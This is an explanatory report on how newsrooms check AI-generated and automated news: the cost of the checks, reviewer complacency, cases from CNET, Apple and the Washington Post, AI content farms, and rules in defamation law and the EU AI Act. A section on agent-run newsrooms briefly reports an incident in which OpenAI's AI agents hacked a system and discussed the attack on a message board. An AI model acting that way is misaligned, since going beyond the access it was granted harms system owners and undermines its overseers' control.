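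The result depends heavily on the estimates used. With the slowest checks and the fastest writing, the program adds 1.2 minutes per story, and with the opposite assumptions it saves about 3.7. Neither extreme is likely, because a long, complicated story takes longer both to check and to summarise. If an editor would also read a short version written by a person, the editor's 1.5 minutes count towards both methods, and the saving rises to 2.8 minutes.

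Checkers spend most of their time reading texts rather than fixing them. With the middle figures, the program would still save time if almost three-quarters of its texts needed a fix. A better model would also save little time as long as people read everything it writes. Cutting the share of faulty texts from 10% to 1% would save only 11 seconds per story.

If the checker doesn't know the story and has to spend three minutes reading the full article first, the total rises to 5.7 minutes, and writing by hand is quicker. Trattner thinks this may explain why office workers report much worse experiences. In a survey by BetterUp and Stanford researchers, 1,150 American employees estimated that each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. He notes that those documents were longer and that the employees were estimating too.

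The condition also leaves out the errors that a checker misses. If a reporter approves every text without reading it, c is close to zero and the program appears to save the most time possible.

### What happens at 3,750 stories a week

Fifteen RADAR templates a week, with 250 local versions each, produce 3,750 stories. If a person spent one minute checking each story, the work would take 62.5 hours a week, more than one and a half full-time jobs.

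That is still far less than the time needed to write 3,750 stories by hand, so the program easily passes the break-even test. But nobody would write that many by hand, so it is fairer to compare the checks with the work of producing the templates. If each of the fifteen templates took a journalist a working day of 7.5 hours, they would take 112.5 hours in total, and the checks would add more than half as much again. One minute is also only enough to read a short news story. Comparing each story with its data might take five minutes, or 312.5 hours a week for all of them, which would need more than eight full-time staff. If RADAR checked only about one story in ten, at one minute each, the checks would take about six and a quarter hours a week.

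RADAR can check only a sample of its stories because they share a template, so an editor who has read a few already knows most of the text in the rest. Sampling doesn't work with a language model that writes each version separately. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a manager at a German broadcaster who imagined articles adapted for a thousand users and said journalists couldn't "read every little bit which is in there". Another interviewee said a broadcaster couldn't employ 15,000 people to double-check AI texts.

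Some publishers already work at a pace that leaves little time for checks. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that one person was writing more than 50 stories a day for the business site. In an eight-hour day, that allows less than ten minutes to choose, draft and check each story.

### Automation complacency

Even with enough time, people may check a usually reliable system less carefully than they should, a tendency called automation complacency. An editor who has spent hours comparing 200 football reports with their data and found no errors can see that the work made no difference, and that skipping any one of the next comparisons will probably do no harm.

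Automation bias, a closely related term, means relying too much on a program's output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) separates it into two kinds of error: accepting incorrect output, and failing to notice a problem that the program missed. In the invented Northbridge match, an editor makes the first kind by approving a false hat-trick, and the second by not questioning a false record because it passed an anomaly check.

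Automatic checks such as VG's second model can make complacency worse, because journalists who come across fewer faults have less reason to stay alert.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people catch errors in figures they believe come from an AI. They paid 2,784 members of the public to look at ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and participants had to accept or reject it. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so they could control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

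| Error in the figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category in the same table | About 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen, so participants could have looked them up.

People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, though the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Half the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. Their overall accuracy was about the same, because they accepted more correct figures and more wrong ones. A newsroom could create the same effect by giving editors one button to approve a story and a long form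 to reject it.

Another result doesn't fit the usual account of complacency. The half of the participants who first saw three correct figures did as well afterwards as the half who first saw three wrong ones. But three is a short run compared with the hundreds of correct reports an editor may read before a faulty one.

The experiment can't show how much of the problem was complacency, because every figure had the same AI label and some errors were hard to spot. The participants also weren't journalists. But more than half the figures in the last seven tables were wrong, which should have kept people alert. An editor whose program makes one mistake in 500 stories might well do worse.

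Because the three catch rates differ, checking changes the mix of errors that readers see. Suppose a batch of drafts has ten confused digits and ten errors of definition. At these rates, checkers would miss about two of the confused digits and seven of the errors of definition, so errors of definition would rise from half the total to almost four-fifths. If these catch rates apply to news, people are worst at catching errors of meaning, such as misattribution, and these are becoming the typical errors of language models.

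### Journalists who kept the AI's lines

A study in a student newsroom comes closer to real working conditions. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) followed five journalism students for 14 weeks as they made short news videos for TikTok. They had a GPT-4-based tool that turned news articles into scripts. A faculty member acted as editor and recorded the flaws in the first version of each of their 26 videos. She attributed 11 of the 15 major flaws and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI.

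The students reported editing about half the text of these scripts and then spoke the lines on camera. Yet they kept phrases such as "a little bird told me", which is out of place in news because journalists are supposed to identify their sources. When the researchers asked why, the students typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK". Two professional television journalists who tried the tool in a shorter study also accepted flawed suggestions.

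These counts don't show that the AI wrote worse scripts than the students. The students used the AI for 20 of the 26 videos (77%), and its share of the flaws was almost the same, at 76%. When the AI drafted a script and a student edited it, the editor blamed the AI for any remaining incorrect information. Most of the flaws concerned tone or clarity. The most common major flaw was a tone so cheerful that the script sounded like an advertisement.

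The study shows that people trained to be critical can read a bad line, say it aloud and still not object to it. It also suggests that feedback helps. The editor discussed every video with the students, who gradually learned what to expect from the tool, and their later videos generally needed fewer changes. Someone who approves stories alone and never hears about the errors they missed can't learn this way.

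### CNET and the Daily Beast

In November 2022, the personal finance team at CNET, an American technology site, began using an AI tool to draft short explainers. Editors prepared the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said an editor with expertise in the topic would review and fact-check every article, according to B&T, an Australian trade magazine. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that CNET later corrected 41 of the 77 articles the team published.

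One explainer implied that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year. It would earn $300, bringing the total to $10,300. The figure was calculated correctly but described wrongly, so an editor who checked only the arithmetic could have approved it.

The correction rate of 53% makes the articles sound worse than they were. Guglielmo said only a small number needed substantial correction, while others had minor problems such as incomplete company names or vague wording. Without a similar audit of staff-written CNET articles, it is also hard to tell how much the AI added to the usual number of mistakes.

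After somebody outside CNET pointed out errors in one article, the finance team reviewed all 77 articles again and found many more errors. The same team had missed them the first time, even though its members evidently knew enough to catch them. They were probably more careful the second time because they expected to find errors.

More recently, the American news site the Daily Beast tried using AI to write its "cheats", news summaries of about 150 words. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. In its *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence*, the site promises that its journalists and editors will take part in every step of AI work and rigorously fact-check it before publication. If staff followed that code, at least one person had checked the faulty summary. One error isn't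 enough to calculate an error rate, but these summaries were short, like the ones that Bergens Tidende finds quick to check.

### Election quizzes in Norway

Before Norway's parliamentary election in September 2025, the country's leading news sites offered quizzes that told readers which party was closest to their views. An error in one could affect many voters, because people completed the broadcaster NRK's quiz 2.9 million times and its rival TV2's quiz 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

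Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed nine managers and journalists at NRK, TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet between January and November 2025 for *The GenAI Catch-22*. All four organisations had trained staff to use AI, and their guidelines required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication. The managers trusted their journalists to be critical, and one said source criticism should be second nature in the profession.

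TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern because its experienced political journalists were busy. She used two AI tools to search and summarise the parties' programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not always when it looked right. The quiz had four or five errors, which she attributed to her own checking or, in part, to a problem of definition. Her method is natural under time pressure, but it works badly with language models because their false answers usually look right.

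Checking against the source wouldn't have solved every problem. A second reader can help too, and is most useful if they know something the first doesn't. One question from the AI contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. The intern didn't recognise it as a loaded term, but an economics journalist did when the quiz went round for comments, and the intern took it out.

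NRK had planned a larger quiz than usual because it expected AI to speed up the work. Its quiz maker, the most experienced of those interviewed, found errors in the AI's suggestions, some of them serious. Correcting them took him longer than doing the work himself, so he stopped using the AI. That left him with the larger quiz and what he called "an insane amount of work". A project on political TikTok videos ran into a similar problem. NRK's AI manager said that going through 10,000 AI-generated fact checks by hand was as impossible as going through 10,000 videos.

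At Dagbladet, the journalist put his quiz questions to two AI systems and double-checked the facts where their answers differed. This saves time, but it misses any error both systems make. Colleagues also checked the quiz before publication, but he didn't know whether they had used AI.

The "Catch-22" in the title is that newsrooms need experts to spot the AI's errors, but using AI heavily may stop journalists from becoming experts. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation in general has a similar effect, because people lose skills they no longer practise. This is plausible, but ten months of interviews can't show that anybody's skills declined. TV2's intern was already inexperienced, so her case is better evidence of a more immediate risk, that managers assign a difficult job to a beginner because AI makes it look easy. Reisjå was on study leave from NRK during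 the research, though the manager she interviewed there wasn't her own.

### Sources that the AI never found

Journalists also use AI to research stories. A reporter can open every source the AI cites and confirm every claim, but this won't reveal relevant sources that the AI didn't retrieve.

Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia, and several described such gaps. A Chinese journalist was looking for information about a foundation in the Middle East, but the AI couldn't find anything in Arabic. It also couldn't read official accounts on WeChat, where some Chinese companies publish announcements that appear nowhere else. When the journalist asked about a topic they had covered before, the AI's answer consisted entirely of their own earlier reporting, which they could easily have confirmed.

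The researchers also tested the problem directly by asking three AI systems an open question whose answer was in a publicly available German investigation. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly once the researchers supplied the investigation's web address, but a reporter who didn't already know about it would have had no reason to think that anything was missing.

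Yu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate the problem. They didn't measure how common it is or compare AI with ordinary search engines, which also miss pages. Reporters working without AI overlook sources too, and one interviewee pointed out that journalists often go back to the same experts. AI could introduce them to others. But a list of search results at least lets a reporter see which sources are available, whereas an AI's finished answer doesn't show the ones it left out.

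A similar gap arises after publication, when an AI adapts an editor-approved article for different readers. In a second test, models rewrote 12 articles for five audiences each. They kept the main idea every time but only about 75% of the facts that the researchers considered essential. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by only about five percentage points.

### Who takes the blame

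Managers may still benefit from checks that people can't carry out properly, because those checks give them someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the person closest to the failure absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong.

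Yu and colleagues apply her idea to journalists. Managers choose the AI tool and decide how many stories the newsroom publishes, and a journalist has to approve each one. If there are too many to check, approval becomes a formality. The publisher can still tell readers that a person reviews everything, and when an error appears, it can identify the journalist who approved the story. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* also raises the concern that review can become a formality. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) write in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of earlier research, that editorial judgement can pass to language models without anybody deciding that it should. The journalist may then be responsible for decisions that, in practice, the model made.

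CNET's response to its errors fits this pattern. The company said in a statement that it was looking for further inaccuracies that editors had missed, "as humans make mistakes, too". Motherboard, the technology site that had asked for comment, took this as an attempt to blame the editor. The AI had also copied phrases from other publications. Guglielmo said that in a handful of stories, either the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the tool had missed the copying, according to Plagiarism Today's *CNET’s AI Plagiarism Debacle*.

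Journalists often accept this responsibility. One of the German interviewees described a colleague who had to leave her position after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. The interviewee felt sorry for her, since she had been busy and stressed, but still thought she was responsible because "we own our stories". A journalist at a Chinese state-affiliated organisation was less willing to accept responsibility, saying, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far."

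Blaming the checker can be fair. The New York Times reporter who published the invented Poilievre quotation could have compared it with a recording or transcript of the speech, and reporters were responsible for their quotations long before AI. Blame is much harder to justify when a proper check was never possible, for example if an editor had to approve Quakebot's earthquake story within a minute.

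Trattner responds to the wider criticism by arguing that checking works if the right person does it. A reporter who has just finished a story already knows what the summary should contain, so the check is quick and errors are easy to spot. Bergens Tidende's development editor told him that the summaries "almost never" contain invented content and that, as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one. An AI specialist at Schibsted, which owns the newspaper, told him that invented content is "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI-generated content in general. Trattner accepts that he can't tell whether the newspaper gets good results because the task is easy or because the checker knows the story.

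An error in the Sacramento Bee's article about Eric Swalwell suggests that knowing the story isn't enough to catch mistakes, because the reporters who missed the error had worked on the original story. The piece was a full article with several anonymous witnesses, so there was more to compare and mix up than in a summary of a few lines. CJR suggests that the extra work may have been part of the problem, since reporters now have to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

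The newspaper removed the faulty sentence without publishing a correction, which seems to have broken company policy. Unannounced changes like this make any publisher's clean record harder to trust. Trattner's reply also applies only to stories that somebody has reported. Nobody at RADAR has first-hand knowledge of the burglaries in 250 towns, although a local newspaper reporter may know about one of them.

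A publisher can find out whether its review is a formality by adding known errors to some drafts and removing them before publication. If editors catch only 12 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about 40% of similar real ones. The planted errors need to include misattributed quotations and missing facts as well as wrong numbers, or editors will seem better at checking than they are. Managers can then give each editor fewer stories to approve, rather than wait until a real mistake is published and ask who approved it.

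## When news is published without a person checking each item

A publisher that finds its review has become a formality can improve the review or drop it. News agencies stopped reviewing some financial stories years before language models arrived, and their reasons are still fairly sound. Publishers also release several newer products unchecked, but their reasons are much weaker.

### Alerts for traders

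Reuters and Bloomberg sell information terminals to stock traders. When a company announces its results, a program reads the announcement, finds the profit per share, compares it with the forecast and sends a headline to the terminal almost instantly. *Automated Content Production* gives the example "IBM missed expectations by 0.12: 3.02 versus 3.14". To write this headline, the program only has to subtract one number from another and choose between "beat" and "missed".

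An editor could probably check that headline in 20 seconds. By then, traders with a faster source would have bought or sold, and the share price would already reflect the news, so the subscriber would lose most of what they were paying for. Diakopoulos concludes that traders value speed enough to accept some errors.

Errors in unchecked alerts can cost traders money. If the program misread 3.02 as 3.20, it would report that IBM had beaten expectations by 0.06, and some traders would buy before anybody noticed the mistake. Traders can protect themselves by waiting for a second source, but only if they know that nobody has read the alert. In 2017, Fanta found that Reuters usually labelled its automated stories but not its single-line alerts, though professional subscribers presumably knew how the alerts worked.

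Reuters also has more control over its data than most publishers. It finds and structures its own financial data, so it doesn't have to persuade a supplier to fix a recurring fault. At least four of the agencies in Fanta's survey depended on outside sources.

### The Associated Press's earnings stories

Speed doesn't explain why AP stopped reviewing its automated earnings stories, because an editor would have time to read each one before publication. The stories go out five or ten minutes after a company's announcement, and sometimes an hour after it. Local papers may then publish them for readers who own a few shares.

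AP reduced its review of automated earnings stories in stages. When it began automating them in July 2014, its journalists checked every story and reported errors to the software supplier, Automated Insights. From October 2014, AP published stories without that check. Outsiders still can't test the editors' claim that errors then became rarer. AP was still publishing automated earnings stories in July 2026.

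AP could have had staff check every story. At five minutes each, checking 4,400 stories a quarter would take an average of about 28 hours a week, less than one full-time job, though the work would bunch up because many companies report in the same few weeks. According to Fanta, AP said automation had freed three full-time staff, whom it moved to other tasks.

That was a sensible use of their time if reading the stories would have caught few errors. An editor who saw only the finished text would have been unlikely to notice the mismatched share counts in the Netflix story. Automatic checks on the figures, and people who keep the company data up to date, address such errors more directly.

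Investors seem to respond to the stories. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied 2,433 companies on American exchanges whose earnings AP hadn't covered before automation. By October 2015, about two-thirds had received some automated coverage. *Automated Content Production* reports that trading volume in the covered companies rose by about 11% relative to the rest, and that their shares became easier to buy and sell.

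A typical AP earnings story repeats figures the company has already announced and adds analysts' forecasts. The extra trading therefore probably came from investors who would otherwise have missed the news, though trading volume doesn't measure whether they traded wisely.

If a correct story affects trading, a false one can too. Diakopoulos raises the possibility of a hacker altering a profit figure in AP's data so that a company appeared to beat its forecast, then making money from investors who believed the story. A check for a 90% fall in the share price wouldn't detect a change of a few cents, and an editor reading the story probably wouldn't either.

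### Local sport and property sales

Delay matters even less for stories about amateur football and house sales, but each has so few readers that review is hard to pay for. As a rough guide, the Washington Post's automated coverage of the 2016 elections drew just over 500,000 page views across about 500 articles, or about 1,000 views each. If advertising brings in $10 per 1,000 views, an article with that many earns $10, and ten minutes of checking by a journalist who costs $60 an hour would use up all of it.

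Some publishers also earn subscription or sponsorship revenue from these stories. Automated articles on property sales brought the Swedish company MittMedia hundreds of subscribers in their first few months. Klackspark, the local football site, had about 30,000 visitors a month in early 2017 and attracted sponsors fairly easily.

The head of United Robots, which makes software for football reports, estimated that it had saved one client about $150,000 in a year. Part of the saving came from no longer having freelancers phone grounds for the results. He was describing his own product, and some of the work had only moved to the people who now collect the data centrally. The client also lost the check that those calls provided.

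Errors in these stories usually do little harm. For example, if a woman sells her house to her son for half its value, a program may report the sale as a remarkable bargain. The family might be annoyed and the neighbours misled, but the publisher can correct the article the next day.

### When skipping review is worthwhile

Skipping review lets a publisher send trader alerts without delay and run local stories that earn less than a check would cost. In both cases, skipping review makes sense when the expected harm of errors is smaller than the cost of checking plus the value lost to delay.

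Let p be the chance that an item contains a serious error, H the average harm such an error does, c the cost of checking and d the value lost to delay. If checkers caught every error, skipping review would be worthwhile when

p × H < c + d

Checkers miss errors, so only the harm that they would prevent should count. If r is the share of serious errors they catch, the condition becomes

p × r × H < c + d

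The following table applies it to a share alert and a crime report, using only invented inputs. Checking costs $60 an hour and takes 30 seconds for the alert and ten minutes for the crime report.

| | Share alert | Crime report |
|---|---|---|
| Value if published at once | $100 | $40 |
| Chance of a serious error (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average harm of a serious error (H) | $20,000 | $10,000 |
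| Share of errors a checker catches (r) | 90% | 90% |
| Harm that checking prevents (p × r × H) | $18 | $90 |
| Cost of checking (c) | $0.50 | $10 |
| Value lost to delay (d) | $90 | $5 |
| Net value without review | $80 | −$60 |
| Net value with review | $7.50 | $15 |

Checking the share alert would cost $90.50 and prevent $18 of harm, so the publisher should skip the check. The crime report is worth checking because $15 spent on the check prevents $90 of harm. A better program could make that check not worth its cost, but it would have to make a serious error in fewer than one report in 600.

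When checking is poor, the condition can favor full automation even for items that do more harm than good. If an overworked editor catches only 10% of the errors in crime reports, the check prevents $10 of harm and isn't worth its $15 cost. But an unchecked crime report still does $60 more harm than good, so the publisher shouldn't run it unless it can improve the check or the program. Full automation is therefore justified only if the item's value also exceeds its whole expected harm, p × H.

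The answer also depends on whose harm the publisher counts. The person wrongly named in the report bears most of the $10,000 in harm. If the publisher expects to lose only $1,000 from such an error, checking saves it $9 but costs $15, so it has a financial reason to skip the check. Liability for errors can change that calculation.

The calculations also treat each item separately, which suits language models better than templates. A bad rule in a template repeats its error across stories, so a publisher that doesn't review each story still needs to test its templates thoroughly.

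### Apple's notification summaries

In 2024 Apple added an iPhone feature that used a language model to condense several notifications from one app into a short summary. That December, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself, and the BBC complained to Apple. In January 2025, hours before the world darts championship final began, some BBC Sport users received a summary stating that Luke Littler had won the title, when he had only won his semi-final.

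Apple first promised to make it clearer which notifications were summaries. On 16 January 2025 it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that summarising may change the meaning of a headline.

BBC journalists had written the original alerts, but the phone summarized whichever ones its owner hadn't yet read and put the BBC's name on the result. If an app sends ten alerts in a day, there are 1,013 possible groups of two or more, so the BBC couldn't have approved a summary of every group in advance, even if Apple had asked it to.

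The benefit was also small. A summary saves readers a few seconds of reading headlines that are already short, and a false report of a suicide is a serious harm to accept for that.

### The Washington Post's personal podcasts

On 10 December 2025 the Washington Post announced "Your Personal Podcast", an AI-generated audio briefing in its mobile app. Listeners could choose the topics, length and AI hosts, as Tani (2025) reported for Semafor in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*.

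The Post already knew from internal tests that the scripts were poor. Tani obtained a summary of the tests for a second article, *‘Iterate through’* (2025). In three rounds, testers judged between 68% and 84% of the scripts unpublishable. The reviewers thought more small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much and could add new risks. The product team recommended a release anyway, with a label warning of possible errors, and planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

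The failure rates overstate how often the scripts contained a serious error, because the Post told its testers to fail any script they were unsure about. Some of the faults staff described were only mispronunciations, but others were serious by a newspaper's standards, including invented quotations, quotations attributed to the wrong person and a source's opinion presented as the paper's own position. If the released version did no better than the best round of tests, someone who listened every day would hear roughly five unpublishable scripts a week.

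The Post's head of standards called the mistakes "frustrating for all of us", and one editor wanted the paper to withdraw the tool immediately. A spokesperson replied that it was still a test version and that this is how companies develop digital products. The Post planned to carry on, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. A product manager at a rival organisation defended the idea to Tani, saying that users often ask for personalised news. But a Reuters Institute researcher told him that people worry about missing important stories when their news is personalised.

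A public test is a normal way to find faults in an app's buttons and menus, but it is less effective at finding invented quotations, because most listeners can't recognise them.

No editor could have approved these podcasts one by one. If listeners choose three topics out of 20, one of four lengths and one of two pairs of hosts, there are 9,120 combinations. At eight minutes each, they would take an editor 1,216 hours to hear once, and the news would have changed by then. Checking a sample, as RADAR does, wouldn't help much because the scripts share no template.

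Errors in personalised output are also less likely to be caught, because fewer people see each item. Thousands of people can notice a mistake in an article, as a reader apparently did with the invented Poilievre quotation, but a false sentence in a personal podcast may have only one listener. If that listener doesn't notice it, nobody else will, and a correction on the Post's website probably won't reach them.

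A publisher could let listeners choose among approved items instead. An editor can listen to 60 two-minute items in two hours, and a program can then arrange them to suit each person without changing a word. The result would sound less like a conversation made for one listener, but an editor would have checked every statement.

### Sites with no editors

Some websites publish machine-written news with no sign that an editor is involved. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages by 17 March 2026. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues list its criteria in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. There must be clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of a site's content and strong evidence that people don't significantly oversee it. The site must also look like ordinary journalism and not clearly disclose its use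 of AI.

Pangram's detection software finds likely sites, and NewsGuard's analysts confirm them. NewsGuard said the total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. At that pace, the total would have reached about 5,600 to 7,300 by early December 2026.

The true number of AI-generated news sites is almost certainly higher. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 in French alone, according to *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). He began in early 2024, when Google Alerts sent him to unfamiliar sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. The sites' articles were translations or AI paraphrases of real journalism.

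The two counts probably differ so much because NewsGuard needs evidence that nobody supervises a site before counting it. One sign it looks for is a chatbot's error message left in an article, so operators who delete those messages are harder to catch. Both counts cover sites rather than articles or readers, so they don't show how much of this material people see.

Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites that Manach found. They have little reason to check articles before publishing them, because their income comes largely from advertising, an article costs almost nothing to produce, and an anonymous site has no reputation to lose. If a site attracts complaints, they can move it to a new web address.

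An operator that buys an established news site can exploit the site's reputation until it is gone. In September 2026, Maggie Harrison Dupré and Jon Christian investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling publications, including Silicon Canals and Space Daily, and filled them with AI-written articles. They found plagiarism, invented material and fake authors with fraudulent credentials. Most of the readers seemed to come from Google, whose news service often placed the articles at the top of users' personal feeds. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company stopped publishing after the investigation, at least for the time being.

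### Newsrooms run by AI agents

A few people are openly testing whether AI agents can run a newsroom. In *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, Abu-Fadel (2026) describes outlets in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States that have varying amounts of human review.

The best documented example is RuntimeWire, an American technology news site that the entrepreneur Ryan Merket launched in May 2026. Its AI agents search court databases, company filings, forums and social media for stories, then write, edit, fact-check and illustrate them. Merket usually reads a story before publication. But he told Kate Knibbs of WIRED in August that if the agents decide a story carries few legal risks, the AI editor publishes it and he reads it afterwards. Salkever reports in *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* that Merket made the final decision on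 about six in ten stories over a recent month. On that basis, roughly four in ten were published without a person checking them first.

RuntimeWire is fast. At a security conference in Las Vegas that month, OpenAI staff gave new details of an incident in which the company's AI agents had hacked a system and discussed the attack on a message board. Merket, who wasn't there, saw a post about the talk, gave his agents the transcript while the talk was still going on, and had a story online about six minutes later. WIRED, which had reporters at the conference, published its story more than three hours after his.

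The story had a typing error below the headline. It also focused on the agents rebuilding their message board, while Knibbs thought it stranger that they had created one at all. She found the site's articles flat and overloaded with information. Salkever, who edits publications for a foundation that promotes AI agents, admires them more. He points to an investigation in which RuntimeWire found signs of an unannounced meeting recorder in the code of Anthropic's Claude app, then published details that let others check the same files. He doesn't know how much of that work Merket did himself.

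By August, RuntimeWire had published nearly 2,000 stories and corrected three, or about one in 670. But a correction count includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed and Merket accepted. A full review of a few hundred stories, like the one CNET's staff did, would be far better evidence of the error rate.

The site costs roughly $100 a day to run, excluding Merket's own work, which he puts at 14 to 16 hours a day. Even a newsroom of agents therefore relies heavily on one person, and his judgement doesn't always protect readers. He told Knibbs that he had withdrawn some accurate scoops about start-up companies because the companies asked him to.

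Sorting stories by legal risk is a rough way of applying the inequality, because the stories most likely to harm somebody go to a human reader. But an AI system does the sorting, so it may misjudge the stories that most need that reader. A story can also be false without posing any legal risk to the publisher, for instance if it gives the wrong release date for a product.

Established publishers are more cautious. Mediahuis has been testing AI agents on routine news since early 2026 and reports "very encouraging results", but a person reviews and publishes each story, according to Press Gazette's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out first-line news reporting*. Diakopoulos told WIRED he doubted that mainstream journalists would readily give up control over the wording and framing of their stories.

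He also wasn't sure that agent-written sites have much of a human audience. But their unchecked stories may still reach people through chatbots' answers. In research he described to Knibbs before its publication, he and a colleague tested AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude on four topics, and 16% of the sources the tools found were AI-written.

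## Law, labour agreements and readers' trust

Even if programs almost never made mistakes, publishers would need someone to be responsible for their news. If a story wrongly names a man as a murder suspect, he needs a person who can correct it and a person or company he can sue, since he cannot sue a program. Defamation law, new rules on AI, union contracts and readers' preferences all give publishers reasons to keep people involved, but some of these pressures improve accuracy much more than others.

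### Who pays for a false accusation

Defamation law lets people claim compensation for false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, they generally also have to prove that the publisher was at fault, and the degree of fault they must prove depends on who they are.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials suing for defamation have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court later extended the rule to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states choose a lower standard for private individuals, as long as that standard required some fault. Most states chose negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care.

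The district attorney whom Hoodline accused of murder is a public official, so he would have had to prove actual malice. If Hoodline had accused a private person instead, such as a witness, a court would ask what a careful publisher would have done. It might consider whether anybody read the story before publication, whether the program had made similar mistakes before and how hard the fact was to check. Looking up a defendant's name in the court record takes a few minutes, so a publisher that hadn't done so would be in a weak position.

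The threat of a lawsuit may still not make checking worthwhile for a publisher. In the previous section's invented crime report example, a $15 check has a 0.9% chance of catching a serious error, so it pays for itself only if such an error would cost the publisher more than about $1,670. Leaving aside the publisher's own legal bills, lawsuits would cost that much on average only if about one victim in six recovered the full $10,000 that the error costs them. Many people who could sue never do, because lawyers are expensive.

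Negligence also becomes harder to prove as programs improve. A publisher whose program makes one serious error in a million stories could plausibly argue that relying on it was reasonable. English law is stricter on publishers because claimants don't have to prove negligence, although they must show serious harm to their reputation. The publisher can defend itself by proving that the statement was true or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. The second defence would be difficult if nobody at the newspaper had read the story.

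In cases brought by public figures, the American rule could favour publishers that don't check what they publish. In *Sullivan*, the court required proof that the people responsible for the publication had the necessary state of mind. An editor who doubts a quotation and runs it anyway may well have it, but if nobody read the quotation before publication, nobody could have doubted it. A politician could argue that publishing the output of a program known to invent quotations is reckless, and the Washington Post's internal podcast tests would be useful evidence. But courts usually look for serious doubts about the particular statement, so the argument might fail.

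Publishers can't count on a warning label to protect them. In 2025, a court in Georgia rejected a claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, after a journalist using ChatGPT got a false answer that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes and on the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the answer. But newspaper readers are more likely to believe what they read, because they expect somebody to have checked it.

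### What counts as review under the EU's AI Act

Defamation law applies after a false story has appeared, but Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act applies whether or not a text is false. It requires organisations that use AI to generate or alter text to label that text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't need a label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

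The rule has applied to publishers since 2 August 2026, with no delay. Lawmakers postponed a related duty, which requires AI companies to watermark their systems' output, until 2 December, according to Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements*.

The European Commission's guidelines (2026) define human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that somebody such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. A quick look, a grammar check, an editorial policy or a review by a second AI is not enough to avoid the label.

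Under the guidelines, the exemption no longer applies if an AI substantially rewrites an article after an editor has approved it. The publisher must then review each new version or label it. This matters for publishers that adapt approved articles for different audiences, since models tend to drop essential facts when adapting them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* also advises companies to review their contracts with journalists and distributors, so that whoever makes the decisions about a text is also responsible for labelling it.

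The duty to label does not cover every kind of automated news.

- Sport: a routine report of Northbridge's 3–2 win probably isn't a matter of public interest, though a report of the collapsed roof would be.
- Templates: the Act doesn't treat a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. Most template stories, such as Quakebot's, would therefore need no label, even if nobody had read them.
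- Personal summaries: the guidelines don't count a chatbot's news summary as published if only the user who asked for it can see it. An article that a publisher generates for one reader might escape the rule for the same reason, although no editor is likely to have read it.

The rule for audio and video is stricter in one respect, because a publisher must label a "deep fake" even if an editor has checked it. A deep fake is material that AI has made or altered, that resembles real people or events and that could pass as authentic. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper podcast that clones the voices of its regular presenters.

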